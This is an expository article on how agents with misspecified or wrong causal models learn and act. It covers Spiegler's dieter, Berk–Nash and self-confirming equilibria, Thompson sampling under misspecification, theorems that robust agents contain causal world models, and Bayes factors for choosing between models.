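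If the agent keeps holding the needle high every day, the forced days will eventually far outnumber the natural ones and the estimate will approach 31%. Its forecasts for the forced days will then be correct. But it will also calculate that storms would occur on about 46% of days without its efforts (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 31%), and it will credit itself with preventing a third of them.

More data of this kind can't help, because the agent's framework has no variable for how the needle came to be high. If the agent added one, it could estimate the 10% and the 31% separately.

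### Spiegler's dieter

Spiegler (2016), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, developed an economic theory of agents with wrong causal graphs. He assumes that the agent has access to correct long-run frequencies, which removes any problem of small samples. If the true distribution is *p* and the agent's graph is *R*, the agent believes

$$p_R(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i p(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i \text{ in } R)$$

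Every factor is a true conditional frequency, but the product can be false if *R* is wrong. Spiegler's later paper, *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality* (2021), connects this formula to Bayesian learning. An agent that considers all the distributions consistent with *R*, and no others, will converge on $p_R$ if it sees independent draws from *p*. This is the convergence to the best fit that Berk described, with a graph defining the set of hypotheses.

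Spiegler's best-known example is a dieter deciding whether to take a supplement. *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (Spiegler, 2017) sets it out with three variables, each 0 or 1: her action *a* (1 if she takes the supplement), her health *h* (1 if it is good) and a chemical level in her blood *c* (1 if it is abnormal). Her health is good half the time, whatever she does. The chemical is abnormal only when she is unhealthy and has not taken the supplement. Her payoff is *h* − *ka*, where *k* is the cost of the supplement, so she should never take it.

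The true graph is *a* → *c* ← *h*. The agent reverses one arrow and believes *a* → *c* → *h*, so she thinks a normal chemical level will make her healthy.

Let *α* be the share of days on which she takes the supplement. On days with an abnormal level she is always unhealthy. On days with a normal level she is healthy with probability 1/(1 + *α*). Taking the supplement raises the chance of a normal level from one half to 1, so she estimates its benefit as

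$$\left(1-\tfrac12\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha}=\frac{1}{2(1+\alpha)}$$

The real benefit is zero. If she never takes the supplement, she thinks it would raise her chance of good health by 50 percentage points. If she always takes it, this falls to 25, because many of her normal readings now come from unhealthy days on which the supplement has hidden the symptom. When *k* lies between 0.25 and 0.5, neither extreme is stable. At *α* = 0 the supplement looks worth taking, and at *α* = 1 it doesn't. Her behaviour is consistent with her beliefs only when the estimated benefit equals the cost:

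$$\alpha=\frac{1-2k}{2k}$$

Spiegler calls this a personal equilibrium. It is a special case of Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which agents act optimally given beliefs that best fit the data their actions produce.

When the supplement costs 0.4, the dieter takes it on a quarter of days. She believes she is healthy 80% of the time with it and 40% without it, but the true figure is 50% either way. Her average is still right, since a quarter of 80% plus three quarters of 40% is 50%. Ambuehl and colleagues report Spiegler's general result that an agent whose graph has no v-collider is always right about the overall frequency of each variable, such as how often she is ill, and can be wrong only about what it depends on.

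She loses 0.1 per day on average, a quarter of the cost. If the cost falls to 0.3, she takes the supplement on two thirds of days and loses 0.2 per day, so within this range a cheaper supplement makes her worse off.

She could discover the mistake by comparing her health on days with and without the supplement. Spiegler offers two reasons why she might not. Her model draws her attention to some correlations and away from others, and joint data on supplements and health may be hard to get, so she uses the chemical as a substitute. We don't need the same explanation for the barometer agent before it intervenes, because its graph agrees with everything it has recorded. The dieter's graph is not Markov equivalent to the true one, and her own records could contradict it. When her chemical level is normal, she is always healthy without the supplement and healthy half the time with it, but her graph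 implies that these two chances are equal. The theory therefore depends on her never checking, a strong assumption when the evidence is this easy to look up.

Ambuehl and Huang tested the theory in an experiment in 2025. In the dieter's situation, only the chain can justify believing that the action affects the outcome. Anyone who reasons with the chain must also believe that the action has no further bearing on the outcome once the middle variable is fixed. The subjects' beliefs violated this condition, and mixtures of several graphs did not explain their beliefs either. When the experimenters changed the probabilities, behaviour moved in the direction Spiegler's theory predicts, but by much less. People may make errors like the dieter's without fitting a graph to the data as she does.

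### How much a wrong graph costs

The damage depends on which arrows are wrong. Spiegler (2014), an earlier version of the 2016 paper, points out that adding arrows to the true graph never biases beliefs, because the richer graph can still represent the true distribution. The only drawback is that the agent needs more data, since it has more parameters to estimate. Removing or reversing arrows can be much worse.

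Ambuehl and colleagues describe a calculation by Kfir Eliaz and co-authors (2020) for an analyst who wants to know how salt affects longevity. Longevity takes decades to observe, so the analyst fits the chain salt → blood pressure → longevity. With normally distributed variables, the fitted correlation between salt and longevity is the product of the two correlations along the chain. If the true correlation between salt and longevity is zero, the squares of those two correlations can add up to at most 1, so the fitted correlation can be as large as 0.5. An analyst who can choose a long enough series of intermediate measures can bring the fitted correlation arbitrarily close to 1.

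Acting on a wrong graph can also be less costly than one would expect. In Spiegler's paper on reverse causality, the private sector forecasts inflation after observing money growth *θ*. Inflation equals *θ* plus noise, so the best forecast is *θ*. Employment depends on inflation, on the forecast and on further noise, but the forecasters believe that employment is an independent cause of inflation. Their forecast is

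$$\frac{\theta}{1+\tau(1-\lambda)}$$

where *τ* is the ratio of the variance of the inflation noise to that of the employment noise, and *λ* measures how far expected inflation cancels the effect of actual inflation on employment. If *τ* = 1 and the forecast has no effect on employment (*λ* = 0), they predict only half of the inflation that money growth will cause. They attribute the other half to employment, which they wrongly treat as unrelated to money growth.

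If *λ* = 1, the forecast is exactly right. Only unexpected inflation then affects employment, and when the forecast is correct, the unexpected part is just noise. Employment therefore becomes unrelated to money growth, so the forecasters' behaviour has made their false assumption true. An outside economist with the same graph would still be wrong about what causes what, but the error does not harm the people acting on it.

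### Does competence require a correct causal model?

When the cost is above 0.5, the dieter never takes the supplement. This choice is optimal even though her causal graph is wrong, so good performance in one situation doesn't show that an agent has the right causal model. Richens and Everitt (2024) asked in *Robust agents learn causal world models* whether good performance across many situations does show this.

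A sailor can illustrate their method. She reads the barometer each morning and stays in port if the chance of a storm is above 20%. On ordinary days she sails on high readings and stays in on low ones, whether or not she thinks the needle causes storms. But if she learns that someone has fixed the needle at high, her decision depends on her causal graph. With the right graph she puts the chance of a storm at 31% and stays in port, while with the wrong one, in which the needle causes storms, she still puts it at 10% and sails.

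One can learn more by varying the odds. Suppose she knows that someone holds the needle high with probability *q* and otherwise leaves it alone. If she then sees a high reading, the chance of a storm is

$$\frac{0.07+0.24\,q}{0.70+0.30\,q}$$

This passes 20% when *q* is about 0.39, so a sailor with the right graph and probabilities will switch from sailing to staying in port at that point, while one who believes in the needle will never switch. An observer who sees only a sailor's decisions can tell which kind of sailor she is, and the exact switching point gives an equation that the underlying probabilities must satisfy.

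Richens and Everitt generalise this. They define a local intervention as changing a variable's value by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing it, shifting it by a constant or reversing a yes-or-no value. A mixture applies one of several such interventions with given probabilities. They proved that, for almost all decision tasks of a certain kind, the optimal policies under *all* mixtures of local interventions determine the full causal graph and its probabilities for every variable with a path of arrows to the agent's payoff. However it was built or trained, an agent with these policies would have all the information in the true causal model.

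The theorem covers tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment and the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities. "Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, such as when a variable changes only the spread of an outcome, not its average, and so doesn't affect the best decision. If the agent's expected payoff under each intervention is only within a small amount *δ* of the best possible, its policies still determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to *δ*, though weak causal links may be missing from it.

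The result depends mostly on the range of interventions. The agent has to do well after any local change to any variable in its environment, including variables it can't observe, though it is told what the change was. That is close to requiring correct answers to causal questions from the start. Surprisingly, one can recover how all the relevant variables affect one another by watching a single decision under enough interventions. Richens and Everitt expect that competence under fewer interventions would imply a less complete model, but their theorem doesn't establish how much less complete, and real agents face only some of these changes.

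The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the right graph. It implies that an agent trained only on passive records of readings and storms can't be competent under all these interventions unless it has a further assumption that settles the direction of the arrows, or happens to guess the direction correctly. Richens and Everitt apply this point to machine learning, arguing that no training method can guarantee that a system will transfer what it has learned to new conditions if the training data don't identify the causal structure.

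Several later papers relax the assumptions. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. The 2026 paper considers an agent that isn't told which environment it is in and sees only its own history, so any knowledge it has of the environment must be in its memory.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) varied the agent's goals instead of its environment. Their agent lives in one fully observed environment and must achieve multi-step goals. An observer can estimate the probability that an action in a given state leads to some result by offering the agent a choice between two goals: that the result occur at most *k* times in *n* attempts, or that it occur more than *k* times. A competent agent picks the likelier goal, so the value of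 *k* at which it changes its choice reveals the probability, much as the sailor's switching point did. If the true probability is one half, the estimate is accurate to within about 0.075 for an agent that reaches at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 100 steps.

This predictive model contains less than a causal graph. It includes the effects of the agent's own actions, but Richens and colleagues show that it generally does not determine the direction of causation between two variables that change at the same time. An agent can therefore pursue any goal in its present environment without knowing that direction, but it may need to know it to adapt when the environment changes. An agent whose goals must be achieved on the next step does not need even the predictive model. Richens and colleagues constructed an optimal agent of this kind whose behaviour reveals nothing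 about the probabilities.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the 2025 theorem to agents that choose at random and to partly observed environments. Cifuentes also showed that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough. For agents that face a fixed range of tasks, *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) derives only a partial model. As long as nobody touches the needle, the sailor is such an agent, and she can believe that the needle causes storms without ever making a worse decision.

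## When the agent's own actions produce its evidence

Berk's theorem doesn't cover agents whose actions affect what they observe, but most agents are like this. A shop that charges high prices learns how customers respond to high prices. The dieter's estimate of the supplement's effect depended on how often she took it.

An agent whose actions produce its evidence has no single best-fit parameter, because the value that fits best depends on how the agent acts. Its actions depend on its beliefs, and the data they generate shape what it believes next. To predict where the agent will end up, we have to find a pattern of action that generates data leading the agent to beliefs under which it keeps acting the same way.

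### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, a paper that reached its final form in 2016, gave the standard definition. Let $Q(\cdot \mid a)$ be the true distribution of outcomes after action *a*, $Q_\theta(\cdot \mid a)$ the distribution according to the parameter value $\theta$, and $\sigma(a)$ the share of the time that the agent takes action *a*. The misfit of $\theta$ is its KL divergence, averaged over the actions the agent takes:

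$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_a \sigma(a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big)$$

The pattern $\sigma$ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief $\mu$ about the parameter such that:

1. every action with $\sigma(a)>0$ maximises the agent's expected payoff under $\mu$, and
2. $\mu$ gives positive probability only to parameter values that minimise $K(\sigma,\theta)$.

In a game, both conditions apply to every player. Nash equilibrium has the same first condition but requires correct beliefs instead of best-fitting ones. An action the agent never takes has zero weight in the sum, so a parameter value can give badly wrong predictions for that action and still fit best.

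If the agent settles on one action, that action must be a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Once the agent takes only action *a*, its data are independent draws from one distribution, so by Berk's theorem its beliefs concentrate on the parameter values that best fit the results of *a*. Since the agent keeps choosing *a*, *a* must be optimal for beliefs concentrated arbitrarily closely around those values. Expected payoffs change continuously with beliefs, so *a* must also be optimal for some belief that meets the second condition.

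The argument needs a condition on hypotheses that assign zero probability to events that can happen, as an example adapted from Esponda and Pouzo shows. Machine A breaks down on a quarter of days, and machine B, which is cheaper to run, on three quarters. The agent considers two hypotheses. Under the first, A never breaks down and B breaks down on three quarters of days, so the agent prefers A. Under the second, both break down on a quarter of days, so it prefers B. A single breakdown of A permanently rules out the first hypothesis, and the agent then runs B for ever, even though the first hypothesis is exactly right about B and would lead the agent to choose A.

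Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) prove in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* that if several hypotheses tie for the best fit to an action's results but predict different results, the agent can settle on that action only if it is optimal under each of them. In their example, a shop chooses a whole-number price from 3 to 7. Its customers' valuations are spread evenly between 3 and 7, but the shop thinks the range is either 0 to 8 or 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half the customers buy. The low range predicts 37.5% and the high range 62.5%, so the two ranges tie. Since 5 is the best price under the high range, it is a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

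The shop still can't settle on 5. As with the agent that considered only 0.25 and 0.75 for a fair coin, its log odds follow a random walk with no drift. Eventually a bad run of sales makes the low range more probable, and the shop cuts its price to 4. At that price 75% of customers buy, as the high range predicts, so the shop goes back to 5. It repeats this forever, although it earns only 2.5 per customer at a price of 5 and would earn 3 at a price of 4.

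### Self-confirming equilibrium

An agent can also keep a false belief because it never sees the evidence against it. In a self-confirming equilibrium, the agent's actions are optimal given its beliefs, and those beliefs predict exactly what it observes. The beliefs can still be wrong about actions it doesn't take. According to Formenti's *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), the idea comes from Pierpaolo Battigalli in 1987 and from Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, who developed it independently in 1993.

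Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack describe a central bank that lets its currency float because it thinks a fixed exchange rate would probably bring a 90% chance of a speculative attack. The true chance is 10%, which the bank had considered possible, but a floating currency attracts no attacks whichever figure is right, so the bank never discovers its mistake. In the full example the bank also has a wrong model of economic booms, but its mistake about attacks doesn't depend on that.

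In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, beliefs only have to fit the evidence as well as the model allows. If the model contains the truth, the smallest possible misfit is zero, and a belief with zero misfit correctly predicts the results of every action the agent takes. Esponda and Pouzo use this to prove that a Berk–Nash equilibrium is self-confirming whenever the model is correctly specified. When the model is misspecified, the agent can be wrong even about the results of actions it regularly takes.

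### A buyer who ignores selection

Esponda analysed a buyer of this kind in 2008. Suppose a buyer makes offers to a series of sellers. Each good is worth between 0 and 1 to its seller, with all values equally likely, and 0.3 more to the buyer. Sellers accept any offer at least as high as their own value. The buyer learns what a good is worth only after buying it.

An offer of *a* succeeds with probability *a*. The goods he gets are worth *a*/2 to their sellers on average, and so *a*/2 + 0.3 to him. His expected profit is

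$$a\left(\tfrac{a}{2}+0.3-a\right)=0.3a-\tfrac{a^2}{2}$$

The best offer is therefore 0.3, which earns 0.045.

The buyer knows how often sellers accept each offer, but he assumes that the value of what he buys doesn't depend on the price. If he thinks the average value is *m*, he expects to earn *a*(*m* − *a*) from an offer of *a*, so he offers *m*/2. The goods he then buys are worth *m*/4 + 0.3 on average. His belief matches this average only if *m* = *m*/4 + 0.3, which gives *m* = 0.4 and an offer of 0.2.

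At this offer, the goods he buys are worth 0.4 on average and he earns 0.04, as he expects. He is wrong only about offers he doesn't make. He thinks an offer of 0.3 would earn 0.03, because he would pay more for the same goods, but the higher offer would attract better goods and earn 0.045. His behaviour is therefore a self-confirming equilibrium as well as a Berk–Nash equilibrium, despite his misspecified model.

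Now suppose he also sees the value of the goods he fails to buy. He learns that goods are worth 0.8 on average and offers 0.4. The goods he gets at that price are worth only 0.5 on average, so he earns 0.04 instead of the 0.16 he expected. If goods can take only finitely many values, which keeps the misfit finite, this kind of outcome is a Berk–Nash equilibrium but not a self-confirming one. The extra information corrects his belief about the average value of goods, but he earns no more than before because he now offers too much instead of too little.

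### A monopolist who never settles

Esponda and Pouzo prove that, under their conditions, a Berk–Nash equilibrium exists if the agent has finitely many actions. But the agent may have to alternate between actions, as in an example they take from the economist Yaw Nyarko and analyse again in their 2026 survey.

A monopolist can charge 2 or 10. She sells 34 units on average at the lower price and 2 at the higher one, so her average revenue is 68 or 20, and she should always charge 2. She believes average sales are *α* − *β* × price, with *α* between 33 and 40 and *β* between 3 and 3.5, and that the noise around this average has variance 1. The values *α* = 42 and *β* = 4 match average sales at both prices exactly, but her model excludes them.

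| Prices she charges | Best-fit parameter values | Revenue she expects at 2 | Revenue she expects at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 2 | *α* = 40, *β* = 3 | 68 | 100 |
| Only 10 | *β* from 3.1 to 3.5, *α* = 2 + 10*β* | 53.6 to 60 | 20 |
| 10 on one occasion in 36 | *α* = 40, *β* = 10/3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

If she always charges 2, she comes to think that 10 would earn more, and if she always charges 10, she comes to think that 2 would. So neither price alone is an equilibrium, and she can't settle on either.

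She can alternate in equilibrium only if she expects the same revenue from both prices, which requires *α* = 12*β*. Let *s* be the share of occasions on which she charges 10. When *s* is small, the best-fit values are *α* = 40 and

$$\beta=\frac{3+92s}{1+24s}$$

Setting *β* to 40/12, or 10/3, gives *s* = 1/36.

If she has charged 10 less than 1/36 of the time, her estimate of *β* is below 10/3, and 10 looks better. If she has charged it more often, 2 looks better. Her choices therefore push the share back towards 1/36. Esponda and Pouzo show that the share converges to 1/36 with probability 1, although the price itself never converges. The monopolist keeps switching because she changes her mind about which price is better, not because she randomises.

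Her average revenue is 66.7, which is what she expects from either price, but her sales forecasts are wrong at both. She expects to sell 33.3 units at the lower price and sells 34, and she expects to sell 6.7 at the higher price and sells 2. The equilibrium is therefore not self-confirming. Each time she charges 10 instead of the lower price, she loses 48 in revenue, which averages about 1.3 across all occasions.

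Nyarko described the first cycle of this kind in 1991. He also showed that the monopolist's price converges to the best one if her model is correctly specified. Jin has since found that cycles can occur in correctly specified models too, when the agent switches between explanations that fit equally well. But this happens only for a set of true parameter values that has probability zero under a smooth prior.

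### Would a patient agent experiment its way out?

The buyer and the monopolist choose whatever looks best today. A patient agent can sometimes discover its mistake, because it would accept a loss now in return for information that improves its later decisions. If the central bank took the 10% figure seriously and cared enough about the future, it would try a fixed exchange rate. But an agent calculates the value of an experiment from its own beliefs, so, as Fudenberg and colleagues point out, a bank that is sure enough of the 90% figure will never try a fixed rate, however patient it is.

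Esponda and Pouzo prove a more general result under a condition called weak identification. It requires all the best-fit parameter values to give the same predictions about the actions the agent takes in the steady state, though their predictions about other actions may differ. The agent then expects to learn nothing from its usual actions, because no result could favour one of these values over another. It expects to learn at least as much from any other action, so if it still prefers its usual actions, it must be because it expects a higher immediate payoff from them. A patient agent can therefore settle only on behaviour that an impatient agent with the same beliefs would also choose.

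If only one parameter value fits best, the agent becomes certain of it and sees no value in any experiment. Once the buyer is sure that goods are worth 0.4 on average, he expects an offer of 0.3 to cost him 0.01, and he expects to learn nothing from it.

Making the buyer experiment wouldn't help much. Suppose he had to offer 0.2 half the time and 0.3 the other half. The goods he bought would be worth 0.43 on average, and he would conclude that they have the same average value at any price and that his best offer is 0.215. The higher offer would bring him better goods, but his model has no parameter for that difference. The monopolist already gets data on both prices forever and is still wrong about both. Experiments can correct beliefs that are wrong for lack of evidence, as the bank's are, but the agent still interprets the results within its framework.

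A patient agent may keep changing its actions where an impatient agent would settle on one, because the patient agent may continually see a benefit in experimenting. Esponda and Pouzo attribute this 2017 result to Fudenberg, Gleb Romanyuk and Philipp Strack.

### Randomised exploration

Many learning algorithms explore by acting partly at random. In Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its posterior probabilities, acts for one period as if that hypothesis were true, and then updates on the result. The method performs well when the true hypothesis is among the agent's hypotheses. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) worked out what happens when it is not, for an agent with two hypotheses and two actions.

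One of their applications is to a firm learning about demand. Suppose the firm thinks average sales at price *p* are either 8 − *p* or 12 − *p*, with normal noise of variance 1. The best price is 4 under the first hypothesis and 6 under the second. The last two rows of the table give two possible true demands, neither of which the firm considers.

| Demand | Average sales at 4 | Average sales at 6 |
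|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis, 8 − *p* | 4 | 2 |
| Second hypothesis, 12 − *p* | 8 | 6 |
| Steep true demand, 15 − 2*p* | 7 | 3 |
| Flat true demand, 7.5 − 0.5*p* | 5.5 | 4.5 |

With the steep demand, each price produces evidence against the hypothesis that led the firm to choose it. At 6 the firm sells about 3 units, which is closer to what it would expect under the first hypothesis, and at 4 it sells about 7, which is closer to what it would expect under the second. Dai and colleagues call this the self-defeating regime and prove that the firm's beliefs fluctuate forever. The numbers here are symmetric, so in the long run the firm charges each price half the time. It earns 28 on average at a price of 4 and 18 at a price of 6, so it averages 5 less per period than if it always charged 4.

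With the flat demand, each price produces evidence *for* the hypothesis under which that price is best. The firm eventually becomes certain of one hypothesis and charges the corresponding price forever. Which hypothesis it settles on depends on early luck. If the firm starts at even odds, it has a 50% chance of ending up at a price of 4, where it earns 22 per period instead of the 27 it would earn at 6.

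If one hypothesis fits better at both prices, the firm becomes certain of that hypothesis and does well only if the hypothesis happens to recommend the better price. In each of these cases, the agent can keep losing a constant amount per period despite exploring at random.

In the self-defeating regime, the firm's beliefs never reach a fixed point, so Dai and colleagues place the regime outside the Berk–Nash framework. But the framework still predicts how often the firm charges each price. The firm's log odds between the two hypotheses can't drift in the long run, so the hypotheses must fit equally well on average over the prices it charges. If the firm can charge only 4 or 6, it must charge each half the time, which is also the Berk–Nash equilibrium.

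### When behaviour converges

The monopolist keeps changing her mind partly because she has only two prices, so a small change in belief can move her from one to the other. *Convergence in models of misspecified learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2021) considers agents that can adjust their actions by small amounts and whose beliefs can be summarised by a single number. It proves that, under fairly weak further conditions, these agents' beliefs and actions converge with probability 1.

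For example, if the buyer believes that the average value is *m*, the goods he buys are worth 0.3 − 0.75*m* more than he expects. This difference is positive when *m* is below 0.4 and negative when it is above, so on average new purchases move his belief towards 0.4. Each purchase is also a smaller share of his evidence than the one before, so it moves his belief less, and the random fluctuations die out.

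Some problems have several stable beliefs. In an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm produces one or two units, and its competitor sees this choice before producing one or two units itself. The competitor produces two with probability 2/3 if the firm produces one, and with probability 1/3 if the firm produces two. The firm's profit is its own output times (4.5 − total output), so it earns 2.33 on average by producing two and 1.83 by producing one. But it wrongly believes that the competitor's choice doesn't depend on its own. If it produces one, it sees the competitor usually produce two, and calculates that expanding would reduce its profit to 1.67. If it produces two, it sees the competitor usually produce one, and keeps producing two. Either outcome can become permanent whatever the firm's initial beliefs, as long as they don't rule out any value for the competitor's chance of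 producing two.

In this example, each output is the only optimal choice under every belief that best fits the results of that output. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this property is necessary and sufficient for a strong kind of stability, in which an agent will settle on an action with probability as close to 1 as one likes if its beliefs start close enough to the best fit for that action.

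One can also rule out some long-run actions without knowing whether behaviour converges. In a 2025 paper, Esponda and Pouzo call a set of actions self-justified if each action in it is optimal for some belief that best fits the data from some mixture of actions in the set. An action is Berk–Nash rationalizable if it belongs to the largest such set. They report in their survey that, with probability 1, every action the agent takes infinitely often is Berk–Nash rationalizable.

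For the buyer, only one offer is rationalizable. If he knows that every good is worth between 0.3 and 1.3 to him, he will never offer less than 0.15 or more than 0.65. Offers in that range bring him goods with an average value between 0.375 and 0.625, which justify only offers between about 0.19 and 0.31. Repeating this reasoning shrinks the range until only 0.2 remains, so he must converge to 0.2 whatever he believes at first. The same method rules out neither of the monopolist's prices, because each is optimal given the data from the other. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) finds the same pattern in a two-action model of how language models behave.

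A nearly correct model does not always lead to nearly correct beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo describe a counterexample by Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii (2023). An agent wants to learn whether her ability is low or high. In each period she chooses how much effort to put into a test, and she succeeds with probability (effort × ability) + *b*, where *b* is the chance of succeeding without effort. She slightly underestimates *b*. Effort lowers her utility and its only benefit is that it helps her learn, so she puts in less as she becomes more certain.

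Suppose her ability is 0.2, the alternative is 0.6, and *b* is 0.11, though she thinks it is 0.10. At an effort of 0.5, she succeeds 21% of the time. She would expect 20% if her ability were low and 40% if it were high, so the evidence favours the truth. But as she becomes sure that her ability is low, her effort falls. At an effort of 0.02, she succeeds 11.4% of the time, while she would expect 10.4% if her ability were low and 11.2% if it were high. The evidence now favours high ability, so she can't remain confident that her ability is low. When she is nearly sure that it is high, her effort is again very small, and the evidence supports that belief. She ends up certain that her ability is high, and would do so however small her error about *b* was.

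## Choosing between models by Bayes' rule

The buyer who ignored selection couldn't learn by experimenting that higher offers bring better goods, because his model has no parameter for that effect. If he also considered a model that has one, his purchases would be evidence about which model to use. Bayes' rule applies to this choice much as it does to parameters, with an extra averaging step.

### Two models of a coin

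Suppose an agent has two models of a coin. In the fair model the chance of heads is exactly 0.5, so there is nothing to estimate. In the free model it can be anything from 0 to 1, with a uniform prior. To compare them, the agent needs each model's marginal likelihood. For a model *M* with parameter $\theta$ and evidence *e*, this is

$$P(e \mid M)=\int P(e \mid \theta, M)\,p(\theta \mid M)\,d\theta$$

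The marginal likelihood is the average of the likelihood over all the parameter values, weighted by the prior. The agent could compute it for every possible sequence of flips before flipping the coin, and Sosa and colleagues call the resulting distribution the prior predictive distribution.

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods. Multiplying the prior odds by it gives the posterior odds:

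$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid e)}{P(M_0 \mid e)}=\frac{P(e \mid M_1)}{P(e \mid M_0)}\times\frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_0)}$$

In *Bayes Factors*, Kass and Raftery (1995) trace the method to a 1935 paper by Harold Jeffreys, who wanted to quantify the evidence for a scientific theory. Researchers often report only the marginal likelihoods or the Bayes factor because, as Berger and Pericchi note, the prior probabilities of models can be contentious and readers can supply their own.

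In 20 flips, the free model makes every number of heads from 0 to 20 equally likely, at 1/21 each. The fair model puts most of its probability on numbers near 10.

| Heads in 20 flips | Probability under the fair model | Probability under the free model | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.6% | 4.8% | 3.7 for the fair model |
| 11 | 16.0% | 4.8% | 3.4 for the fair model |
| 13 | 7.4% | 4.8% | 1.6 for the fair model |
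| 15 | 1.5% | 4.8% | 3.2 for the free model |
| 18 | 0.02% | 4.8% | about 260 for the free model |

If the agent starts at even odds and sees 15 heads, its posterior probability for the free model is 76%. A conventional significance test would reject the fair coin at the 5% level, since a fair coin gives a result at least this lopsided only 4.1% of the time. The Bayesian agent still gives the fair model a 24% probability, because 15 heads isn't very probable under the free model either.

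### The penalty for flexibility

With 11 heads, the free model's best-fitting value, 0.55, makes the data about 1.1 times as probable as a fair coin does. The free model still has a lower marginal likelihood than the fair-coin model, because it averages over all values, including ones like 0.1 and 0.9, under which 11 heads would be very improbable. With 15 heads, the best-fitting value is 0.75, which makes the data 13.7 times as probable as a fair coin does. Averaging reduces this advantage to a factor of 3.2.

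In both cases the free model incurs a penalty of roughly a factor of four. Physicists call this the Ockham factor, after William of Ockham's advice not to do with more what one can do with fewer. According to Nuclear TALENT's course text *Bayesian model selection*, it depends on how wide the prior's range is compared with the range the data permit. After 20 flips, the values that fit well take up about a quarter of the range from 0 to 1.

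The agent doesn't need a separate preference for simplicity. MacKay (2003) explains in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* that a model's probabilities for all possible data sets must sum to 1, so a model that can fit many data sets can't give each of them a high probability.

One can also see the penalty as the result of the poor forecasts the free model makes while it is learning. The marginal likelihood of a run of flips is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each flip just before it happened. The free model starts at 50% for heads, but after one head it gives 2/3 to another, and after two heads it gives 3/4. If the coin is fair, these early forecasts are worse than a steady 50%. They improve as the flips accumulate, so the fair model's lead grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of flips. After 1,000 flips with 500 heads, it is only 25 to 1. The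 agent abandons the fair model much faster when it is wrong. If 600 of the 1,000 flips are heads, the free model leads by about 20 million to 1, because a steady 50% is then a bad forecast on every flip.

An old logical objection is that the fair model can't be more probable than the free one, because a fair coin is a coin with some chance of heads between 0 and 1. Karl Popper raised a problem of this kind in 1934, and Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober revived it for curves sixty years later. Every straight line is a quadratic curve whose squared term is zero, so "the curve is a line" can't be more probable than "the curve is a quadratic".

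Henderson, Goodman and colleagues (2010), in *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories*, answer that the rival models are different recipes for generating curves, not sets of curves. Suppose the linear recipe has probability 0.6 and the quadratic recipe 0.4, and the quadratic recipe produces a straight line 10% of the time. The probability that the curve is a line is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, and the probability that it is a quadratic, counting lines as quadratics, is 1. The set of quadratics is still at least as probable as the set of lines it contains, as logic requires, even though the agent prefers the linear recipe.

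### A model's label is another parameter

A recipe is something the agent can be uncertain about in the same way that it is uncertain about a chance of heads. Let *m* be a label, 0 for the fair model and 1 for the free one, and treat the pair (*m*, $\theta$) as a single unknown. Its prior is $P(m)\,p(\theta \mid m)$, so by Bayes' rule

$$p(m,\theta \mid e)\;\propto\;P(m)\,p(\theta \mid m)\,P(e \mid \theta, m)$$

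To find the probability of the label alone, the agent integrates over $\theta$:

$$P(m \mid e)\;\propto\;P(m)\int P(e \mid \theta, m)\,p(\theta \mid m)\,d\theta$$

The integral is the marginal likelihood, so this is the same rule as for comparing models. Choosing between two models is the same as estimating a parameter in a larger model that contains both.

For the coin, the agent can replace the label with a single prior on the chance of heads that puts half its probability on exactly 0.5 and spreads the other half evenly from 0 to 1. After 15 heads in 20 flips, the probability on 0.5 falls to 24%, as before. The agent then gives the next flip a 67% chance of heads, a weighted average of the fair model's 50% and the free model's 73%.

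The larger model is itself a fixed set of hypotheses, so Bayes' rule cannot favour a model that nobody has added to it. If the coin strictly alternates, 20 flips contain 10 heads, and the agent favours the fair model by 3.7 to 1. A third model could let the chance of heads depend on the previous flip, with uniform priors on both chances. If it were included, Bayes' rule would favour it over the fair model by nearly 4,800 to 1.

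The label can also be the wrong kind of parameter, since it forces a choice between models that could both be partly right. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, discuss two models of how people vote. In one, voters choose the party closest to their own position. In the other, they choose a party on their side of an issue and prefer it to be further from the centre. Gelman and Shalizi would build a model in which voters care about both things and estimate how much each matters, rather than put 40% probability on one model and 60% on the other. Continuous model expansion, as they call this approach, often makes better use of the data, but the expanded model still has limits that its builder has chosen.

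### What still separates the two tasks

Choosing a model uses the same formula as estimating a parameter, but it is harder in several ways. One is that the result depends much more on how wide each model's prior is. Suppose an agent has 100 readings with variance 1 and an average of 0.3. One model fixes the true mean at zero, and the other gives it a normal prior centred on zero.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimated mean in the second model | Bayes factor |
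|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.297 | 8.6 for the second model |
| 10 | 0.300 | 1.1 for the first model |
| 100 | 0.300 | 11 for the first model |

Any of these priors would do for estimating the mean, but they lead to opposite conclusions about which model to prefer. As Gelman and Shalizi point out, features of a model that hardly affect the estimates within it can have huge effects on its posterior probability. As the prior widens without limit, the Bayes factor for the second model goes to zero, whatever the readings are.

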